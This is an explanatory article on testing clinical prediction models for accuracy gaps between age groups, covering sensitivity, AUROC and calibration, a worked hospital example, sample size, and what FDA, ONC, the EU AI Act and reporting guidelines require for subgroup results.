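# Testing clinical prediction models for performance gaps between age groups: reporting rules and sample size

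## Clinical prediction models and how their accuracy is reported by age group

A clinical prediction model is a formula or AI system that estimates the probability that a patient has a condition now or will have some outcome later. It combines facts about the patient, such as age, symptoms, blood pressure and laboratory results. For example, PREDICT estimates the chance that a woman with early breast cancer will be alive in five years, and ISARIC 4C estimates the risk that a patient with acute covid-19 will deteriorate. Researchers traditionally built these models with regression and now increasingly use machine learning. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, count more than 300 models for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 for predicting the course of covid-19, and note that very few models of any sort reach routine clinical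 use.

A model's overall accuracy is an average across all patients, and the model may be much less accurate for some of them. Accuracy may differ by age because old and young patients differ in how often they become seriously ill and in how the illness shows. Regulators and reporting guidelines therefore call for separate results for subgroups of patients, such as age bands. Results for some subgroups may be unreliable, however, because a test on thousands of patients may include only a few dozen very old people who had the outcome being predicted.

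### A model for hospital wards

eCARTv5, a product of the company AgileMD, estimates the risk that an adult on an ordinary hospital ward will die or move to intensive care within the next 24 hours. To build it, Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, took the records of 901,491 admissions to seven hospitals in Illinois and fitted gradient-boosted trees to them. This is a machine-learning method that adds up many small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the error that the earlier trees left. The trees draw on 97 variables. The patient's highest breathing rate over the past day matters most, followed by the concentration of oxygen the patient is receiving.

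Each time staff record a new observation, the software recalculates the risk and converts it to a score from 0 to 100. A score of 93 or more counts as moderate risk, and 97 or more as high risk. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the product in June 2024 as an aid to clinical teams, who are not to base treatment on the score alone.

### Testing a model on new patients

External validation means testing a finished model on patients whose data were not used to build it. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into five steps: obtaining a suitable dataset, running the model on every patient in it, comparing the predictions with what happened, assessing whether acting on the predictions would do more good than harm, and reporting the findings. Researchers do not refit the model at any step, because they want to know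 how the existing one performs.

Riley and colleagues use the example of a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack from eight facts about the patient. Its developers used data from 2,188 patients in the western United States who took part in a large treatment trial. Riley and colleagues applied the equation unchanged to 38,642 other participants in the same trial, of whom 2,716 died. This is a fairly easy test, because both sets of patients took part under the same trial protocol.

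The choice of dataset limits what a validation can show about a model's accuracy at different ages. UK Biobank, a very large British research cohort, recruited people aged 40 to 69. Riley and colleagues point out that a validation relying on it leaves a model's accuracy uncertain for everyone younger or older.

Models often do worse on new patients because they have partly fitted quirks of the data used to develop them. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (2025) reviewed 572 studies of machine-learning models for intensive care and found that only 84 included external validation. Where it was done, AUROC, a measure of accuracy defined below, was on average 0.037 lower in the outside data. Accuracy also varies between health systems. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), a sepsis model from the software company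 Epic, in use at hundreds of American hospitals, had an AUROC that ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across four health systems. For this reason, Collins and colleagues dislike the phrase "a validated model", which sounds like an endorsement but may mean only that someone once tested the model, perhaps in a small study with a poor result.

### The measures of accuracy

An **event** is a patient who has the outcome that the model predicts. If a model predicts deterioration and 10 of the 100 patients on a ward deteriorate, the ward has 10 events and 90 non-events. The model flags patients whose predicted risk is at or above a **threshold**. With a threshold of 10%, it flags a patient with a risk of 12% but not one with a risk of 8%. **Sensitivity** is the share of events that the model flags, so it is 80% if the model flags 8 of the 10. **Specificity** is the share of non-events that the model does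 not flag, so it is 80% if 72 of the 90 are unflagged.

Raising a model's threshold for a positive prediction lowers its sensitivity and raises its specificity. In the external validation of eCARTv5, a threshold of 93 gave a sensitivity of 51.8% and a specificity of 93.1%, while a threshold of 97 gave 38.6% and 96.9%, according to the FDA's 510(k) summary (2024).

Three further measures need no threshold. **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen event has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen non-event. The ward's 10 events and 90 non-events form 900 pairs, and if the event has the higher risk in 738 of them, AUROC is 0.82. Random guessing would give 0.5. **Calibration** is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 2 of 20 patients with a predicted risk of 10%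 should deteriorate. The **O/E ratio** is the number of observed events divided by the number expected, which is the sum of all the predicted risks. If the risks on the ward add up to 8 and 10 patients deteriorate, the ratio is 1.25, meaning the predicted risks were too low overall.

The heart-attack model did well on two of these, with an AUROC of 0.81 and an O/E ratio of 1.01. It overestimated risk for patients with a predicted risk above about 20%, but they were a small minority, so the total number of predicted events was still close to the number observed.

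Riley and colleagues prefer not to rely on sensitivity and specificity, because both force a cut-off on predictions that run continuously from 0 to 1. Where a cut-off does guide treatment, they recommend net benefit, which weighs the benefit of acting on the model's flags against the harm. For a ward alarm, though, a cut-off is hard to avoid, since a nurse either gets an alert or does not. Sensitivity also translates directly into how many deteriorating patients the alarm caught and how many it missed.

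Accuracy figures also depend on whether a study counts scores or hospital stays. The eCARTv5 figures count scores. The validation data contained 1,744,044 scores from the 24 hours before a death or a transfer to intensive care, and 902,951 of them reached 93. A patient whose nurses took readings every hour therefore counts for more than one whose nurses took them twice a day. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) includes an analysis that counts each hospital stay once, with 31,951 stays and a sensitivity of 62% at the chosen threshold. Figures calculated in these two ways are not comparable, even for the same model.

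### Accuracy by age band

Churpek and colleagues reported eCARTv5's AUROC by age. It was 0.834 across all 1,769,461 admissions in the retrospective validation. It was highest at ages 18 to 33 (0.861), declined to 0.822 at ages 65 to 78, and was 0.832 at 79 and over. The smallest age band held 232,353 admissions, and few studies have bands that large. The breakdown covers only AUROC, so a hospital could not use it to find what share of its deteriorating 85-year-olds would trigger an alert. The FDA summary gives sensitivity by race and by illness, but not by age.

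Other studies of deterioration in hospital also found lower accuracy at older ages, with exceptions. In *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* (2025), the models' average AUROC was 0.875 for ward patients aged 34 to 48 and 0.848 for those aged 79 and over. *Early Warning Scores in Emergency Department Patients Aged 80 Years or Older* (Covino, Cacciamani Fanelli and colleagues, 2026) examined five simpler scores, which add up points for abnormal vital signs, in 50,645 patients at a hospital in Rome. Four became worse at separating events from non-events as age rose, most markedly past 90, while the fifth improved.

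Nashnoush, D'Couto and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Estimation of Forced Expiratory Volume in One Second/Forced Vital Capacity*, found a much larger gap in the opposite direction in a model that detects airflow obstruction (narrowed airways) from chest X-rays. They tested it on 708 held-out patients from the same Canadian hospital network. Its sensitivity was 0.70 overall, 0.76 at ages 65 to 74, and 0.30 at ages 18 to 44, so it missed more than two thirds of the examinations with obstruction in the youngest group. These misses barely affect the overall figure because only 55 of the 1,618 examinations with obstruction came from that group.

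Those 55 examinations also make the 0.30 uncertain. Researchers express such uncertainty with a **confidence interval**, a range computed from the data by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. The discussion of sample size gives the formulas. The interval ran from 0.15 to 0.46 for the youngest band and from 0.65 to 0.74 for all patients together. Greenland and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the 95% describes the method over many uses, not the chance that one particular interval contains the true value, since a given interval either contains it or does not. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (2026), a review of 55 studies, found this misreading common even among people with advanced statistical training.

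**Power** is the probability that a study will detect a difference of a given size, here a performance gap between two age groups, if the difference is real. Researchers planning a study usually aim for 80% power, which means accepting a one-in-five chance of missing a real gap of that size. A study with ample power to detect a large gap may have very little power to detect a small one.

### An invented hospital model

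Suppose a model predicts, as eCARTv5 does, which ward patients will deteriorate. A hospital tests it on 5,850 patients whose data were not used to build it, counting each patient once. Of these patients, 400 deteriorate. At the hospital's chosen threshold, the model flags 340 of the 400, so its sensitivity is 85%. The table splits this result into four age bands, and its flagged and missed columns count only patients who deteriorated.

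| Age | Patients | Events | Events flagged | Events missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–49 | 2,000 | 40 | 34 | 6 | 85% |
| 50–64 | 2,000 | 120 | 102 | 18 | 85% |
| 65–79 | 1,600 | 200 | 174 | 26 | 87% |
| 80 and over | 250 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| All ages | 5,850 | 400 | 340 | 60 | 85% |

The model misses about one deteriorating patient in seven overall, but one in four among those aged 80 and over. A hospital that saw only the bottom row would have no reason to suspect this gap, because overall sensitivity is an average that weights each age band by its number of events. The oldest band has 40 of the 400 events, a tenth of the weight, while ages 65 to 79 have half. At a sensitivity of exactly 85% in both bands, the model would have flagged 34 events in the oldest band and 170 in the 65 to 79 band. It flagged 30 and 174, so the four fewer in one band are offset by the four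 extra in the other.

A far worse result among the oldest patients would have lowered the overall sensitivity only slightly. If the model had flagged just 20 of their 40 events, no better than a coin toss, the overall sensitivity would still have been 82.5%.

The column of patient numbers is also a poor guide to how thoroughly the hospital has tested the model's sensitivity in each age band. Sensitivity depends only on the patients who deteriorate, and each band has 40 of them. The youngest band has 2,000 patients, of whom 2% deteriorate, and the band aged 80 and over has 250, of whom 16% deteriorate. The sensitivities of 85% for the youngest adults and 75% for the oldest therefore come from equally small groups. Specificity has been tested more thoroughly in the youngest band, which has 1,960 non-events compared with 210 in the oldest.

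The two bands differ by only four patients, with 34 flagged in one and 30 in the other. If the gap of ten percentage points held up, it would matter a great deal on a ward, because it would mean ten more missed deteriorations for every hundred among the patients most likely to deteriorate. The model may work less well for people over 80, or it may have missed a few more of these 40 by chance.

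## What regulators and reporting guidelines ask for, and their reasons

The rules on accuracy in groups such as the over-80s have three requirements. **Representative data** means that the patients in the test resemble those on whom staff will use the model. **Subgroup reporting** means disclosing accuracy for each group separately as well as overall. **Adequate group size** means that a group contains enough patients, or enough events, to support a conclusion about it.

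A study can meet one of these demands and fail another. The invented hospital's test data are representative if about 4% of its ward patients are 80 or over, since 250 of the 5,850 test patients are. The hospital also reports by subgroup, with a row in its table for that age band, but the sensitivity in that row is estimated from only 40 events. Representative data can make adequate group size harder to reach, because they will include few very old patients if the wards have few. To get 100 events in the oldest band with the same mix of ages, the hospital would need 14,625 patients, two and a half times as many as it has.

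### FDA's guidance on AI devices

FDA reviews software that legally counts as a medical device, such as eCARTv5. Its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) describes how manufacturers should test such software and what they should submit when seeking permission to market a device that uses AI.

FDA wants results by subgroup partly because good results in some groups can hide poor ones in another when a manufacturer looks only at the total, as in the hospital's table. Poor results may also make a device unsafe for that group, which could narrow the population for which the manufacturer can market it. Subgroup results also improve labelling, the written material that accompanies a device, because users can see the device's limits.

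The FDA considers AI devices especially prone to unexpected differences between groups. A model learns statistical relationships from data, including accidental ones, and its users usually cannot see which ones it relies on. For example, it may treat a demographic characteristic as a sign of disease because patients with that characteristic were more often ill in the training data. The risk is greater when data for different groups come from different sites. If most of the very old patients in the training data came from one hospital, the model might learn that hospital's record-keeping habits instead of the signs of illness in old age.

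FDA recommends that manufacturers show their test data sufficiently represent the people the device is intended for, and that they describe the mix of age, sex, race, ethnicity and disease severity. A manufacturer that tests few members of a group may not notice that the device fails them. Test patients should generally come from different sites than training patients, and FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse U.S. sites may be appropriate. A manufacturer that lacks information on a characteristic should explain why and justify using the data anyway. These recommendations set no minimum share for any age group.

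FDA's draft says subgroup analysis should generally cover sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, and the site and equipment that produced the data. The labelling should describe performance across important subgroups and give a confidence interval for every estimate. If a device can run at more than one threshold, FDA recommends subgroup results for each. For eCARTv5, whose 510(k) summary predates the draft, that would have meant publishing sensitivity by age at thresholds of both 93 and 97.

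The list includes age but doesn't specify bands, and the choice of bands can determine which gaps a reader sees. Suppose the hospital merged its two oldest bands into one band of 65 and over. The model flagged 174 of 200 events at ages 65 to 79 and 30 of 40 at 80 and over, so its sensitivity in the merged band would be 204 of 240, or 85%, the same as its overall sensitivity. The hospital would still be reporting by age, but readers couldn't see that sensitivity at 80 and over is ten points below the overall figure.

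According to FDA, a study needs enough patients overall for adequate power on its main measure. A subgroup needs adequate power only if the manufacturer makes a specific performance claim about it. For other subgroups, FDA asks manufacturers to try to include "reasonable numbers of patients", so that the results "have meaning and context".

A company that advertised the hospital's model as catching at least 80% of deteriorations in patients aged 80 and over would therefore have to test enough of those patients to support the claim. It would not have to if it described the model only as an alarm for adult ward patients, even though nurses would still rely on it for patients aged 80 and over. FDA does not say how many events make a "reasonable number", so it is unclear whether 40 would qualify.

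The wording for groups with a claim is also vague. FDA writes that the subgroup analysis "should be statistically significant", but a sensitivity of 75% can be significant only in comparison with another value, such as a minimum that the manufacturer promised to exceed or the sensitivity in another age band. These two comparisons can need very different numbers of patients.

FDA's guidance does not bind manufacturers, who may take another approach if it satisfies the law. This document is also still a draft. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on FDA's B-list, which is for documents the agency publishes if resources permit. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that finalising it had become a top priority for fiscal 2027. FDA accepted comments on its priorities until 30 November.

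In 2017 FDA issued final guidance on evaluating and reporting data by age, race and ethnicity in clinical studies of all kinds of devices. FDA encourages manufacturers to consider age when they design a study, recommends ways to analyse differences between groups, and describes how to report the results in public summaries and labelling. It refers readers of the AI draft to this guidance for detail. The 2017 guidance is not binding either, but a law passed in 2022 requires sponsors of certain device studies to submit a diversity action plan, which deals with enrolment and so with representative data.

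### The disclosure rule for health records software

Many prediction tools reach clinicians through electronic health records, and FDA does not review all of them. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a certification programme for records software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes.

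From January 2025, a rule known as HTI-1 required certified software that came with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, to offer users 31 facts about the tool, according to *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a Nonalgorithmic blog post on the rule's repeal. The regulation calls these facts source attributes, and many people call the set a model card. They include who developed and funded the tool, its intended patients and its known risks.

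Several of the source attributes concern age. Under the regulation, whose text appears in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024), developers had to disclose whether the tool used a patient's date of birth and describe how well the training data represented demographic groups, at least for the characteristics that the tool used as inputs. They also had to give quantitative measures of the tool's validity and "fairness" in test data.

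HTI-1 required a description of how representative the data were and some form of subgroup result, but it did not specify which groups to compare, which measure of fairness to use or how many patients each group should have. A developer could also mark some information as unavailable, including everything about external validation. The maker of a sepsis alert could therefore comply after testing it only on held-out patients from the hospitals that supplied its training data.

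ONC is now withdrawing the requirement. It published the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, on 28 October 2026. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a notice from the US Congress's audit office, GAO, says the rule takes effect on 28 December, except for three amendments that take effect on 1 January 2027. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule removes both the source attributes for predictive tools and the duty to manage their risks, including risks to fairness. ONC did scale back other parts of its proposal. The final rule removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, while the law firm Reed Smith counted 34 that the proposed rule would have removed.

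According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of public commenters opposed the removal. Some replied that the main readers had always been the hospital teams that buy software and oversee its safety, not clinicians at the bedside.

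The commenters have the better argument about results by age. Knowing that a model's sensitivity falls after age 80 is of little use to a nurse answering an alarm at night, but very useful to a committee choosing between two products or setting a threshold. After 28 December, such a committee will have to get this information through its contract with the vendor.

### The federal nondiscrimination rule

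The US health department issued its nondiscrimination rule, 45 CFR 92.210, in 2024 under the Affordable Care Act. Hospitals, clinics and other organisations that receive federal health funding must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers both AI and simple paper scores. Since May 2025 they have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use any of these characteristics as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

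Although the rule names age, it does not require a hospital to test a tool on representative patients, calculate its sensitivity by age or include a minimum number of people over 80. The duty to identify tools that use age depends on a tool's inputs, not its results, so it would not cover a model that ignores age but misses more deteriorations among older patients. This may happen, for example, because the model learned mostly from younger patients, whose illness shows differently. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to that model.

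The rule also places the duty on the hospital, although the developer usually has most of the data. HTI-1 gave hospitals a way to find out what the developer knew, and its repeal leaves them with less information for meeting the same legal duty.

### Rules in Europe and international guidance

The European Union's AI Act (2024) classes medical software as high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to use relevant and sufficiently representative data, with appropriate statistical properties for the groups on whom the system is intended to be used. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to give the system's performance for specific groups "when appropriate". Annex IV requires providers to state accuracy for specific groups in the technical documents they prepare for the authorities, without the words "when appropriate",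 so a regulator may see an age breakdown that a hospital does not.

Neither article mentions age or sets a minimum group size, though a regulator could interpret "appropriate statistical properties" as requiring enough patients in each group. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

In 2021, the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's device regulator, the MHRA, published ten guiding principles, *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development*. Under one principle, test data should sufficiently represent the relevant characteristics of the intended patients, including age, in a sample of adequate size. "Adequate" describes the whole sample, so a study could satisfy the principle with very few patients over 80. Another principle is that manufacturers should consider important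 subgroups when they plan their tests.

The World Health Organization (WHO) has concentrated on representative data. *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health* (2023) recommends external validation on data that represent the population in which clinicians will use the system. WHO's policy brief *Ageism in artificial intelligence for health* (2022) is one of the few documents devoted to age. It warns that health data often leave out older people, and calls for including them in data collection and in the design of the technology.

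### Guidelines for researchers

Reporting guidelines for published studies of prediction models have no legal force, but many journals expect authors to follow them.

TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a 27-item checklist for reporting studies that develop or test clinical prediction models. It lists three relevant requirements separately. Researchers should describe how representative their data are. They should report performance with confidence intervals, "including for any key subgroups", such as sociodemographic groups. They should explain how they arrived at the study size and why it was sufficient to answer the research question.

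The item on sample size concerns the study's question, which is usually about overall accuracy. The hospital could therefore follow the checklist by justifying its 400 events, even if it then reported sensitivity for the oldest band from only 40 of them. The width of the confidence interval would show readers how imprecise that estimate is.

PROBAST+AI (2025) is a tool for judging the quality of prediction model studies, not a reporting guideline. Reviewers answer 18 questions about a model's evaluation, covering the patients and data sources, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. The original PROBAST (2019) advised at least 100 events in a validation study. The hospital's 400 events meet that minimum. If it applied to each age band, the two middle bands would meet it, but the youngest and oldest would not. However, the figure was intended for whole studies, and later work on sample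 size has moved away from a single number.

STARD-AI (2025) covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, such as the test of the chest X-ray model. It extends a 2015 checklist that asked researchers to state their intended sample size and how they determined it, and to separate planned analyses of variation in accuracy from exploratory ones. The separation matters for age bands because researchers who try many ways of dividing patients will eventually find a gap by chance.

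STANDING Together (2024) makes 29 recommendations about health data, 18 for people who document datasets and 11 for people who use them. It recommends that developers identify in advance the groups that a tool might put at a disadvantage, then compare its performance across them. The developer of a ward alarm would therefore have to decide before seeing any results whether people over 80 were such a group, which would make it harder to merge them with the 65 to 79 band afterwards.

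The table sorts the rules and guidelines by the demands they make.

| Rule or guideline | Representative data | Results by subgroup | Group size | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft on AI devices | Yes | Yes, including age | Power for groups with a claim, "reasonable numbers" for others | Draft, not binding |
| FDA guidance of 2017 | Yes | Yes, including age | No fixed number | Final, not binding |
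| HTI-1 source attributes | Description only | "Fairness" measure, groups unspecified | None | Ends 28 December 2026 |
| 45 CFR 92.210 | No | No | None | In force |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes, in instructions "when appropriate" | No number | Applies to devices from August 2028 |
| TRIPOD+AI | Description only | Yes, with confidence intervals | Justification for the whole study | Voluntary |
| STANDING Together | Yes | Yes, for groups named in advance | No fixed number | Voluntary |

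Only FDA's draft explicitly requires statistical power within a subgroup, and a manufacturer can avoid that requirement by making no claim about the group.

### How often developers report results by age

Most public documents on AI devices give no results by age. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj, Shiri and colleagues (2025) examined the public summaries of 903 devices. They found clinical performance studies for 505 devices, and 117 of those studies addressed age subgroups (23% of the devices with a study and 13% of all the devices). Sex-specific data were slightly more common, reported for 145 devices.

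Earlier surveys had similar findings. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that the summaries of only 17 of 130 devices mentioned performance in demographic subgroups. Just 71 stated how many patients or images the manufacturer had used in testing, and the median among those was 300. A test of 300 patients with the hospital's patient mix would include about 13 people aged 80 or over, of whom two would deteriorate.

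*A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale, Huang and colleagues, 2024) covered 692 devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2023. For 81.6% of them, the summary did not give the ages of the people studied, so readers cannot tell from it whether older people took part.

These surveys rely on what manufacturers and FDA make public, so they may understate how much testing took place. For example, a manufacturer may have given FDA results by age that were not included in the public summary. But unpublished results are of little use to a hospital deciding whether to buy a device.

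Published studies report basic demographic information more often. In *Reporting of demographic data and representativeness in machine learning models using electronic health records*, Bozkurt, Cahan, Seneviratne and colleagues (2020) reviewed 164 studies of machine-learning models built from electronic health records. Of these, 21% did not report age and 64% did not report race or ethnicity. A study can state its patients' ages without reporting accuracy by age, which is a much stricter standard.

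## When lower accuracy in an age group is a fault of the model

Lower accuracy in one age band is a fault of the model when its predicted risks are wrong for those patients. A model whose predicted risks are correct for everyone can still be less accurate in one band, because the patients there are harder to tell apart or fall ill at a different rate. A developer can correct wrong predictions, but retraining on the same information will not make similar patients easier to tell apart.

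In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) study the best possible model, which gives each patient the true probability of the outcome given the model's inputs. They examine six ways in which groups of patients can differ, and in each case this model can score differently between groups on at least one measure. More training data would not remove these gaps, because the model already predicts as well as its inputs allow.

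The groups often differ in their **case mix**, the distribution of risk factors and disease severity among the patients. Thirty-year-olds and 85-year-olds on the same ward have different case mixes, even if the same illness carries the same risk in both.

### Age as a predictor and as a subgroup

Many clinical prediction models use age as an input because it predicts many outcomes. Patients in the same age band are close in age, so age loses most of its predictive value within the band. They also tend to have similar age-related characteristics, such as chronic illness. The model therefore has less information to distinguish them, and its AUROC within a band tends to be lower than its overall AUROC.

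The extreme case is a model that uses only age. Suppose it gives each of the invented hospital's patients the event rate of their age band (2%, 6%, 12.5% or 16%). Everyone in a band then has the same predicted risk, so every comparison of a patient who had the event with one who did not is a tie. Ties count as half, so the AUROC within each band is exactly 0.5.

Across the whole hospital, the 400 events and 5,450 non-events form 2,180,000 pairs. In 1,212,800 of them, the event comes from an older band than the non-event and so has the higher predicted risk. Another 592,400 pairs are ties, which count as half, so the overall AUROC is (1,212,800 + 296,200) / 2,180,000, or 0.69. It would be higher for an outcome that rose more steeply with age. With three bands of equal size and risks of 0.2%, 2% and 10%, the overall AUROC would be 0.78, but it would still be 0.5 within each band.

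Unlike overall sensitivity, overall AUROC is not an average of the bands' values, because it also depends on comparisons between patients in different bands. These make up 73% of the pairs in the hospital's data, and they drop out when the hospital analyses each band separately. Every band can therefore have a lower AUROC than the whole dataset.

This happens with QRISK3, the tool that England's guideline body recommends for estimating a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. *Predictive performance of a competing risk cardiovascular prediction tool CRISK* (Livingstone, Guthrie and colleagues, 2022) tested QRISK3 on the general-practice records of 494,865 women and 473,392 men. The table gives QRISK3's C-statistic, a version of AUROC for outcomes that occur at different times.

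| Age | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| 25–44 | 0.765 | 0.740 |
| 45–64 | 0.708 | 0.679 |
| 65–74 | 0.641 | 0.606 |
| 75–84 | 0.613 | 0.590 |
| All ages | 0.863 | 0.832 |

The C-statistic of 0.613 for the oldest women may partly reflect their narrower age band rather than a fault in the model. The two oldest bands span ten years each and the two youngest span twenty, so age can help less with prediction in the older bands. Livingstone and colleagues also built a new model, CRISK-CCI, which adds a score for chronic illness and allows for deaths from other causes, but its C-statistic for the oldest women was only 0.616.

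White and Rapsomaniki (2014), in *Covariate-adjusted measures of discrimination for survival data*, found the same effect between studies when they applied one cardiovascular model to 82 studies with 349,137 participants. The model's C-index, another name for the C-statistic, was substantially higher in studies that had recruited a wider range of ages. They proposed an age-adjusted C-index, which in principle compares only pairs of people of the same age. It was much lower and did not depend significantly on the range of ages.

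A wide age range can give even a model made for another purpose a high C-statistic. CHA₂DS₂-VASc scores stroke risk in people with an irregular heartbeat, and gives points for being 65 or over and more for being 75 or over. Its C-statistic for stroke was 0.61 in its development study. Brain, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *External validation of dementia risk prediction models in the EPIC-Norfolk cohort*, used it to predict dementia within five years among people who had joined the study at ages 39 to 79, and obtained 0.80. They attribute this result to the link between vascular health and dementia, but the points for age probably explain much of it. The estimate is also based on only 28 cases.

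Model performance does not always fall with age. In *Non-Invasive Prediction of Metabolic Syndrome Using Explainable Machine Learning*, Berdaweel, Al-Azzam and colleagues (2026) used data from 1,674 outpatients in Jordan to develop models for metabolic syndrome, a cluster of conditions such as abdominal obesity and high blood pressure. Their random forest model, which combines many decision trees, had an AUROC of 0.677 below age 45, 0.693 at 45 to 59 and 0.738 at 60 and over. The confidence intervals for the youngest and oldest groups overlap (0.605 to 0.747 and 0.689 to 0.785), and the researchers warn that they did not design the study to detect such differences. They tested the model by cross-validation, on held-out patients from the same four hospitals.

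All three figures are below the model's overall AUROC of 0.745. This is expected, because splitting patients by any strong predictor lowers the AUROC within the groups, and age is the model's second most important input. Body mass index is the most important, and the AUROC among patients with obesity was only 0.592.

### Measuring how much of a gap comes from case mix

A hospital can estimate the AUROC a model would have in a given group if all its predictions were right. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* (Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg, 2016) describes this benchmark, the model-based c-statistic. The analyst simulates an outcome for each patient in the group from the predicted risk, so that a patient with a risk of 12% has an event in about 12% of simulations. The analyst repeats this at least 100 times and calculates the AUROC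 of the predictions against the simulated outcomes. An observed AUROC well below the benchmark points to wrong predictions, and one close to it suggests that the case mix explains the group's lower accuracy.

Nieboer and colleagues tested the idea on simulated patients with a single risk factor. When they made the patients more alike but kept the factor's effect the same, AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.88, and the benchmark was also 0.88 to 0.89. When they made the patients more varied and weakened the factor's effect, AUROC stayed at 0.92 while the benchmark rose to 0.96. The model now overestimated the factor's effect, but AUROC did not fall because the patients were more varied. In the same way, a model can have equal AUROCs in two age bands and still be wrong for one of them.

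They also validated a model of death after brain injury in 14 sets of patients. Its AUROC fell from 0.71 in the data used to build it to 0.68 and 0.69 in two of the later studies. The benchmark was 0.69 in one of these studies and 0.77 in the other. The model was at fault only in the study with the 0.77 benchmark.

The benchmark takes the spread of predictions as given, which limits the faults it can detect. If the hospital's model lacks a blood test that would separate sick 85-year-olds from well ones, their predicted risks will bunch together, and both the benchmark and the observed AUROC will be low.

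Another method is to weight the patients in one group so that their case mix matches that of another group. The hospital could give more weight to patients aged 65 to 79 who most resemble the over-80s, then compare accuracy. But weighting cannot make up for kinds of patients who are missing from the data (*Rethinking external validation for the target population*, 2026), and few 65-year-olds have the combination of illnesses common at 90.

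Pfohl and colleagues, who use weighting themselves, warn that it can also hide a model's faults. Suppose a model ignores age, and patients with the same test results have the same true risk at any age. Matching the groups on test results will then remove any gap, however poor the predictions are for the results most common in old age. Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend weighted comparisons alongside ordinary results by group.

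### One threshold and different baseline risks

Sensitivity and specificity vary between groups even when a model is perfectly calibrated. For example, a model might assign each ward patient to one of four risk levels, all exactly right, and flag patients with a risk of 10% or more. The table shows its results for 1,000 younger and 1,000 older patients.

| Predicted risk | Younger patients | Events among them | Older patients | Events among them |
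|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800 | 8 | 400 | 4 |
| 5% | 140 | 7 | 320 | 16 |
| 20% (flagged) | 50 | 10 | 200 | 40 |
| 50% (flagged) | 10 | 5 | 80 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 30 | 1,000 | 100 |

Although every risk the model predicts is correct, it flags only 15 of the 30 younger patients who deteriorate, compared with 80 of the 100 older ones. Its sensitivity is therefore 50% among younger patients and 80% among older patients, while its specificity is 95% and 78%. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who deteriorate, is 25% among younger patients and 29% among older patients.

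Sensitivity is higher among the older patients because a larger share of their events occurs at the upper risk levels. To narrow the gap, the hospital could also flag younger patients with a 5% risk, which would raise sensitivity in the younger group to 73%. Staff would then respond to younger patients with a 5% risk but not to older patients with the same risk.

Higher baseline risk tends to raise sensitivity, although the result depends on how the risks are spread. In the invented hospital, 16% of patients aged 80 and over deteriorate, compared with 12.5% of those aged 65 to 79, so we would expect the model's sensitivity to be at least as high in the oldest group. Instead, it is 75% there and 87% at 65 to 79. The difference in baseline risk therefore doesn't explain the gap. Chance might explain it, since the oldest group had only 40 events. Otherwise, the predicted risks are too low for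 the oldest patients, or the model lacks the information to identify those who will deteriorate.

The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), one of the five scores that Covino and colleagues tested in Rome, shows a similar shortfall in older patients. *National Early Warning Score Does Not Accurately Predict Mortality*, a meta-analysis of patients with infections outside intensive care, pooled 21 sets of results. NEWS was more sensitive and less specific where at least 10% of patients died, as expected from the table. But among patients aged 70 and over, its sensitivity was 0.55, against 0.71 overall, and its AUROC was 0.63, against 0.72 in younger patients. Older people with infections generally die more often, which should have raised the sensitivity. These comparisons are between different studies, whose hospitals and thresholds may also have differed.

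Some measures depend even more on how common the outcome is. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises the positive predictive value across all levels of sensitivity. Random guessing gives an AUPRC roughly equal to the event rate, but an AUROC of 0.5 whatever the event rate.

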